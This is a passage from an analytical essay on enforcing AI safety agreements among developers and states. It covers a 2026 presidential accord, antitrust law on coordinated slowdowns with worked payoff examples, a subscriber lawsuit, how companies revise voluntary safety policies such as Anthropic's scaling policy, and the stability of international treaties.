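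The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29 leaves enforcement largely to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its four layers of controls and audits include oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules for now (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

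In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to help with coordination at home and abroad and to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. In June he had called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November outline for legislation adds speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. A regulator that could stop a release or a training run would not have to rely on fines large enough to outweigh the gain.

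To enforce an agreement, a regulator needs more than the right to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which developers would have to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before releasing them. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The centre would therefore need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

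## Keeping an agreement between developers within antitrust law

In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the total reward that contracts maximise includes only the rewards of the agents in the game. A contract can therefore work as intended for the companies that sign it while harming their customers. Antitrust law forbids many such contracts, and it may also forbid AI developers from agreeing to slow development.

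### The same contract in a price cartel

Suppose two companies sell identical AI subscriptions that cost $2 a month to provide. Of 100 possible customers, 60 would pay up to $10 a month and the other 40 would pay up to $6. Each company charges either $10 or $6. Customers choose the cheaper company, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A customer who subscribes gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price.

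| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $240 | $240 | $0 | $480 |
| A charges $10, B charges $6 | $0 | $400 | $240 | $640 |
| Both charge $6 | $200 | $200 | $240 | $640 |

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by charging $6, whatever the other does, so both charge $6 and earn $200, although they could earn $240 each.

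Now suppose the two companies sign a contract under which a company that charges $6 pays the other $210. If the other company charges $10, a company earns $240 by also charging $10 but only $190 by charging $6. If the other charges $6, it earns $210 by charging $10 and $200 by charging $6. Both companies therefore charge $10. Together they earn $80 more than if both charged $6, but their customers lose $240.

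The theorem predicts this outcome, because $480 is the most the two companies can earn together. If the contract also needed the customers' consent, the companies would have to pay them at least $240 for a deal that brings in only $80.

A joint slowdown would also hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models, but it could protect the public. Suppose the companies choose between slow and fast development with the same payoffs as in the table, but a race between them also causes an expected $300 of harm to other people. The total is then $340 if both go fast and $480 if both go slow, so society gains from the contract. But the companies' profits and their reasons for signing are the same as in the cartel. To tell the two cases apart, a court would have to weigh the danger to the public against the loss to customers, which it has little room to do under American antitrust law.

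### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The section covers only agreements, so it does not prohibit a developer from slowing down on its own.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But some agreements are illegal per se, including those that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, and courts will not consider the companies' reasons for making them. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

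Courts make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court still struck down the limits. Developers would find it harder to argue that their product depends on a pause, since they already sell AI without one.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful. Developers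 who defended an agreement by saying that an AI race was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction. But this doesn't clearly set AI apart from engineering, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. Developers might do better to argue that a shared safety test helps competition, because buyers cannot easily judge a model's safety and careful companies need a way to prove their claims. That argument would justify shared tests, but not a limit on how fast models improve.

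Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover treble damages, or three times their loss. In the cartel example, 60 customers overpay by $4 each, so the two companies would owe $720, nine times their gain from the cartel. If the overcharge were the only loss customers could sue for, forming the cartel would pay only if the chance of losing in court was below one in nine.

### When a pause becomes an agreement

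The legal risk depends on which version of the coordinated pausing scheme developers choose. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they promise one another to pause, a court could treat the promise as a per se illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

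A single company's promise can also turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but would presumably need that consent to assist it.

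Felstead's most troubling point is that the terms that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. A signed commitment records what each company promised, and a duty to report failed tests to rivals links their decisions. Inspections and penalties show that each company expected the others to comply. Cartels need similar arrangements. In the subscription example, A has to be able to find out when B charges $6 and collect the $210.

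However, proving that an agreement exists does not always prove that it is illegal. Many lawful joint ventures have written contracts, audits and penalties. These features put developers at risk in a per se case, where proof of the agreement is most of what a plaintiff needs. Under the rule of reason, some of them could help the developers. An independent auditor, a published trigger and an automatic end date would be evidence that the pause went no further than the danger required.

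Developers could try to avoid antitrust liability by making no promises. American courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as an agreement, even when companies watch and respond to one another. Each developer could lawfully decide to keep its development slow for as long as its rivals did. They would then be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without the inspections or penalties that make cooperation more secure.

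A plaintiff could still argue that the developers had a secret understanding. Courts accept circumstantial evidence, including evidence that a company did something that would have been against its own interest unless its rivals had agreed to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that slows down alone gives up profit, so several developers slowing down at once would look suspicious. A strong case that developers need an agreement to slow down would also make it harder for them to explain a joint slowdown without one.

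### The lawsuit over the September statements

Subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. In their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California, they make a single claim under Section 1 and ask for treble damages and an injunction.

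The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

The plaintiffs also argue that coordination began earlier. They cite the July statement, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

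Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs present this request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They present Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. The request is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a company trying to obey the law might also ask for permission, but treating it as evidence gives developers a reason not to ask.

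The public statements set no common limit on development. Their clearest commitment is to admit outside evaluators, which does not restrict output. The plaintiffs could reply that rivals can agree to go slower without agreeing on an exact speed. If the case goes ahead, documents from the private meetings could show whether the companies discussed anything more definite. SpaceXAI may have a stronger defence than the others, because Lehane did not name it among the companies working together.

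*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. For example, if a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $18, five million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year. Treble damages would be $360 million, or 120 times the highest fine in the three state AI safety laws. A developer could therefore owe far more for agreeing to slow down than for breaking its own safety framework.

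Such a loss would be hard to prove, because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been. According to the complaint, the alleged agreement has not yet affected released products, since development takes months, but the companies' incentives to invest and to release models have already changed.

The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. But relying on each company to slow down alone does not resolve the original dilemma.

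The case is at an early stage. As of October 3, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court set the first case conference for December 23.

### What the antitrust agencies have done

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

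The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July 2026, according to *The Prompt* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In November, antitrust experts on a panel the Chamber assembled were still calling for guidance on AI.

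Ferguson was much less friendly to an exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that on September 15 he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. This is consistent with his earlier vote, because guidelines explain how antitrust law applies to a collaboration, while an exemption stops the law from applying.

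The Trump administration was harsher. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it called the companies' request "moat-digging", implying that they wanted protection from competitors. However, a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports.

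### Whether developers need an exemption

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that only Congress can stop private lawsuits. Even if a pause would survive in court, a company's lawyers might advise against it because of the years of litigation, the risk of treble damages and possible suits by state attorneys general, whom federal enforcers do not control.

Felstead suggests two existing statutes as models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits plaintiffs to their actual loss, which would reduce the damages in the subscription example from $360 million to $120 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead would allow only restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with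 a time limit and a right of review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, exempting companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust liability. A similar law for AI could protect developers that share warnings about dangerous capabilities, but it would not allow them to agree to stop work.

Opponents of a broad exemption for safety agreements can point to cases where companies used safety as an excuse to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire safety association might approve plastic conduit for use in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the scheme. A broad exemption could have protected it.

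That history helps explain why almost nobody on the panel described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted a special exemption. Most preferred the existing law, with guidance from the agencies. Guidance is quicker to issue than a statute and easier to withdraw if it proves harmful. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

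Guidance could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, for example if an independent test triggered the pause and it ended once the danger had passed. But the guidance would not bind the courts. One member of the panel also warned that letting safety excuse harm to competition would invite similar claims for other social goals, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such an excuse.

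| Legal position | Who could still sue over a joint slowdown |
|---|---|
| Existing law | Federal agencies, states and customers |
| Favourable agency guidance | Mainly states and customers |
| Amended research act | The same parties as now, but for lower damages and under the rule of reason |
| Full exemption | Nobody under federal antitrust law |
| Legal duty to pause | Nobody, as long as the companies only do what the law requires |

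The case for leaving antitrust law unchanged is strongest for cooperation that does not limit development. Developers can test each other's models, exchange safety methods and report incidents while competing to build better products. One of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns within existing law. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead thinks they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. A joint limit on training carries much more antitrust risk than any of these forms of cooperation.

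Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion has some basis. The leading companies would benefit most from a freeze that kept rivals from catching up, and OpenAI was already working with two competitors without an exemption. Law360 reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. But the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, even if the companies have exaggerated it. Sincerity is not enough to justify an exemption either, because a company that wanted a safe pause could later use the same protection to keep prices high.

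A legal duty to pause would avoid most of these problems. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of capability, each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The government would also choose the threshold, so the companies could not set it to suit themselves. One member of the Chamber's panel preferred regulation for a similar reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. Developers may lawfully campaign together for such a duty, since American law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the resulting rule would reduce competition.

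State law currently offers less help. If developers agreed to write the same limit into the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require, federal antitrust law would still apply to their agreement. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it has a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. None of the three states' framework laws requires a common limit.

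### How European law differs

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place.

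The European Commission has sometimes counted benefits to society under this exception. In 1999 it allowed manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing machine sales to agree to stop making the least efficient models. Buyers would save electricity, everyone would benefit from less pollution, and the manufacturers would still compete on price and other features. A shared minimum safety standard for AI models might qualify on similar grounds. A pause would be harder to justify because it would stop developers from competing to build more capable models.

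In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The agreement slowed the spread of a technology that would have protected the public, and AI developers risk doing the same if they agree among themselves how much safety is enough. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, but has also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

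## Stopping the parties from rewriting their own promises

A company can promise to develop AI safely without making an agreement with its rivals, which avoids most of the antitrust risk. AI developers have made most of their safety promises this way, and can usually change them later. In Christoffersen and colleagues' negotiation, by contrast, no agent can alter the terms once the others have accepted them.

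### What an exit does to the incentives

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma sign the contract under which a defector pays *t*, but either can withdraw just before it moves. Withdrawing lowers a player's payoff by *c*, perhaps because customers and staff object. A player that wants to defect will therefore lose *t* or *c*, whichever is smaller. Since defecting gains it 1, the contract deters defection only if *t* and *c* are both above 1. If *c* is 0.3, the player will still withdraw and defect even if the penalty rises from 1.5 to 500.

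In practice, the gain from defecting varies. Suppose that each month it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. A company that loses 0.3 by withdrawing will keep its promise only in months when the gain is below 0.3, which is 15% of the time. A rival that needs to be two-thirds sure of the company's cooperation, as in the stag hunt described at the start, would want the company to lose at least 1.33 by withdrawing.

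Changing the terms only when every party agrees is safer, because no party loses the agreement's protection against its will. It also lets the parties replace a limit that has stopped making sense, such as a compute cap that better algorithms have made obsolete. But the parties can also agree to cancel a punishment that hurts all of them, such as a return to racing. They are less likely to cancel a payment of 1.5 from the cheat to its victim, since the victim would lose 1.5. The public has no vote, and developers that all find a safety limit burdensome can agree to drop it.

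A release clause frees a party from its promise if a rival defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates with a defector gets −3, while one released in time to defect too gets −2. The clause makes signing less risky and gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Grim trigger and the programs that read each other's code rely on the same kind of condition. The clause works only if somebody can judge correctly whether the rival defected.

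For example, suppose two companies that both comply review each other once a year, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. A single mistake ends the agreement, as under grim trigger. The chance that the agreement lasts five years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each company reads doubtful evidence in its own favour and wrongly finds a breach 20% of the time, the chance falls to 11%. A neutral judge could therefore keep conditional cooperation from becoming an easy way out of the agreement.

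### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to have outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues, but set no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for changing them. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), but Congress has not since enacted such obligations.

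Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

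A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise to protect its models. The company may still have protected them, since companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. The commitments are vague, so the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as compliance. A company with a low score could therefore dispute the standard instead of changing what it does.

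Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is much closer to a promise to pause than anything in the White House commitments. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly.

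The Seoul commitments carry no penalty either. By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

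### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had already made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The original policy said this could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

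Under Version 2.2, Anthropic could still lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The board could also change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission.

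On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

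This is how a player reasons when it expects a payoff of −3 for cooperating while the other defects. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could find out whether it would have kept it.

Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to believe the promise was firm. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of them recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Some of them now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless.

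The board had always had the power to change the policy, so Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without breaking the policy's own rules. That is little comfort to somebody who joined the company because of that commitment. Rivals that saw it dropped will also think promises in later agreements are less likely to be kept.

### Good and bad reasons to revise a policy

Anthropic has better arguments for being able to change how it tests models. Until October 2024, its policy required a comprehensive assessment of accumulated improvements every three months. The company found that this pushed its staff to test often instead of developing better tests, and extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because there was not yet enough scientific evidence to justify a precise figure. A contract that nobody could amend would have kept both rules in force.

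But a company can change how often it tests a model without dropping its duty to stop if the model fails, so critics can accept every change to the testing rules and still object to the February change.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February 24 and July 8. Some revisions made it stricter. In April, for instance, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In July, though, the company reduced the group guaranteed to see unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

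The July revision also reworded the threshold for automated research, one of the capabilities that call for the strongest safeguards. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing. The company says it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That aim is reasonable, but Anthropic is deciding the meaning of a threshold that it would have to act on itself.

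In place of some of the old commitments, Anthropic publishes dated goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In February, for example, it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards as well as outside participants in its bug bounty programme could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6, almost three months early. The same page keeps the original wording of goals that the company has changed, so outsiders can see when it makes a goal less ambitious. However, Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

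The consequences of breaking the policy are also mostly internal. Anthropic investigates reports from staff, takes corrective action and informs the board every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made its models safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53. But Anthropic addresses those laws' requirements in separate documents, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily lead to a fine.

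### Who decides that a rival has defected

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 matches levels of capability with security and deployment measures. Neither company sets a penalty for breaking its framework, and both can revise theirs. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends changes, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process.

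| Company | Condition | What follows | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It delays until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk | It delays until its own safety measures are at least as good | No duty to delay |
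| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's | Safeguards stay in place |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | It may not adopt its own | Not specified |

In all four cases, the company itself judges whether the condition holds, but the rules for doubtful evidence differ. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it is sure about a rival, while Anthropic becomes bound only once it is sure. OpenAI must also announce any reduction in safeguards and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's clause sets no standard of proof.

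OpenAI's clause would also prevent a downward spiral if a rival adopted it. Suppose the rival had weak safeguards and OpenAI lowered its own to just above them. The rival could not then use the clause to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But safeguards are hard to rank, and each company could sincerely believe that its own were stronger.

Anthropic's two conditions don't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind. A developer in that position has the strongest incentive to cut corners, but Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a delay, not that it would delay. If two careful companies both adopted the condition about competitors' safety, each might also wait for strong evidence about the other, and neither would be bound. Evaluators working inside both companies could supply that evidence.

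A developer in the lead can delay only for about as long as its lead, so one that is three months ahead can wait about three months before the clause releases it. Berkowitz quotes a similar claim Amodei made in September, that a slowdown by democratic countries could last only as long as US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Nobody can measure these leads precisely, and a company that wants to speed up has a reason to believe its own lead is small.

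### The White House Accord and an unpublished framework

In 2026 the federal government obtained two more voluntary promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August leading developers agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, but that the public could not see its terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked President Trump on September 9 to release it. As long as a promise is secret, customers, staff and most rivals cannot object when a company breaks it or quietly negotiates a weaker version, which removes most of the deterrent to withdrawing.

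The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. Mascellino describes four layers that each company should have under the accord: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

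The reported terms include no penalty for a breach and no procedure for changing or leaving the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

A company could weaken its safety measures without changing the accord. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the accord sets no common level of danger at which the controls must stop a training run. If a company raised its own threshold, all four layers could still operate as the accord requires. They would be much more useful if the companies agreed at their later meetings on a limit for the auditors to check.

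### A delay that nobody had promised

On November 30, Anthropic slowed down without having committed to do so. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

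The same day, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei calls such measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current, so the policy did not yet include the waiting period.

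This partly answers Sacks, who had dared the companies in September to slow down on their own. It is also better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than another promise would be, because a delay is an immediate sacrifice. The sacrifice may have been small, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors were not worried, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic's intentions from a delay that investors disliked.

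### Making a promise harder to change

Developers could require notice before anyone loosens a limit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that withdraws without warning gains only until the other player reacts. If it had to keep cooperating during a notice period at least as long as the other player's reaction time, both would stop cooperating at the same time, and it would gain nothing by withdrawing. Anthropic can now publish a change to its policy on the day it takes effect, and the three state laws on safety frameworks let developers publish a change up to 30 days after it takes effect.

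A company could still use a notice period to buy chips and plan a large training run for the day the period ends. It could also secretly break the promise before then, so notice works best alongside inspections. Changes that make a limit stricter should need no notice, since a company that discovers a new danger should be able to act immediately.

Requiring an outsider's consent would be a stronger protection. Rival developers have a reason to refuse if only one company wants to loosen a limit, but not if they would all profit from loosening it. Giving them a veto could also create antitrust problems. An independent evaluator would be a better choice, as long as the company could not dismiss it for refusing. However, an overly cautious evaluator might keep a badly designed limit in force. The parties could reduce that risk by making each limit expire on a fixed date unless they renew it,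 but then any party could leave on that date.

Anthropic's trust already has a veto of this sort over some individual decisions. If the company justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by arguing that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this veto over the trust's objections. Requiring the trust's consent to any change that weakens the policy would prevent this, and the company would lose little flexibility when the trust agrees that a rule is out of date.

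A company may also be liable for deceiving people about its safety measures. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors can also sue it over false statements that affected the price. These laws work well against a company that claims to run tests it does not run. They are much less effective at holding a company to a promise, because a company that makes a promise sincerely and later openly changes its mind has generally deceived nobody. Stricter liability might also lead companies to promise less, or to describe their plans as goals.

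A developer could instead deposit money with an escrow agent and forfeit it for loosening a limit without the evaluator's consent, just as it would for breaking the limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would raise *c* as well as *t*. With a deposit of 1.5 at stake either way, a player would lose more by withdrawing than the 1 gained by defecting.

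## Making an AI agreement between states hold

A company that breaks a contract can lose its deposit because a court can order the bank holding it to pay it out. No court has comparable power over states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and enforcing its judgments falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

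States therefore have to enforce their agreements themselves. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. It can also restrict trade with the offender or threaten force, and other states may be less willing to make agreements with a government that has broken one. An agreement lasts only if these responses make it self-enforcing.

### How many states stay in a treaty

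Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models treaties that no third party can enforce. States first decide whether to join. Members then choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version shows how this limits membership. Suppose each unit of effort by any state is worth 1 to every state, and an effort of *q* costs the state making it *q*²/2. A state acting alone makes an effort of 1. In a treaty with *k* members, each makes an effort of *k*, because each unit benefits all *k* members.

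If a member leaves, its own effort falls from *k* to 1, and each remaining member's effort falls from *k* to *k* − 1. Total effort drops by 2(*k* − 1), which is also what the leaver loses in benefits. It saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is therefore at least as good if

2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2, which means *k* ≤ 3

The limit is three however many states there are. With ten states, the payoffs are as follows.

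| Members | Each member | Each outsider | All ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A fourth state would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The stable treaty achieves 12% of the possible gain. With 100 states, a stable treaty would achieve about 0.1%.

In Barrett's fuller model, the benefits of extra effort level off and members choose their effort before outsiders do. A treaty can then attract many members if cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway, but few states stay in if the gains from cooperation are large. A second model treats the treaty as a repeated game and rules out punishments that the parties would later agree to skip. Barrett concludes from both models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

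AI is a more favourable case because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries, and in the simple model a treaty between two states is stable. But a state outside an AI treaty might overtake the members, whereas a state outside a climate treaty only benefits from other countries' efforts. A treaty between the two leaders would therefore become less attractive to both as others caught up.

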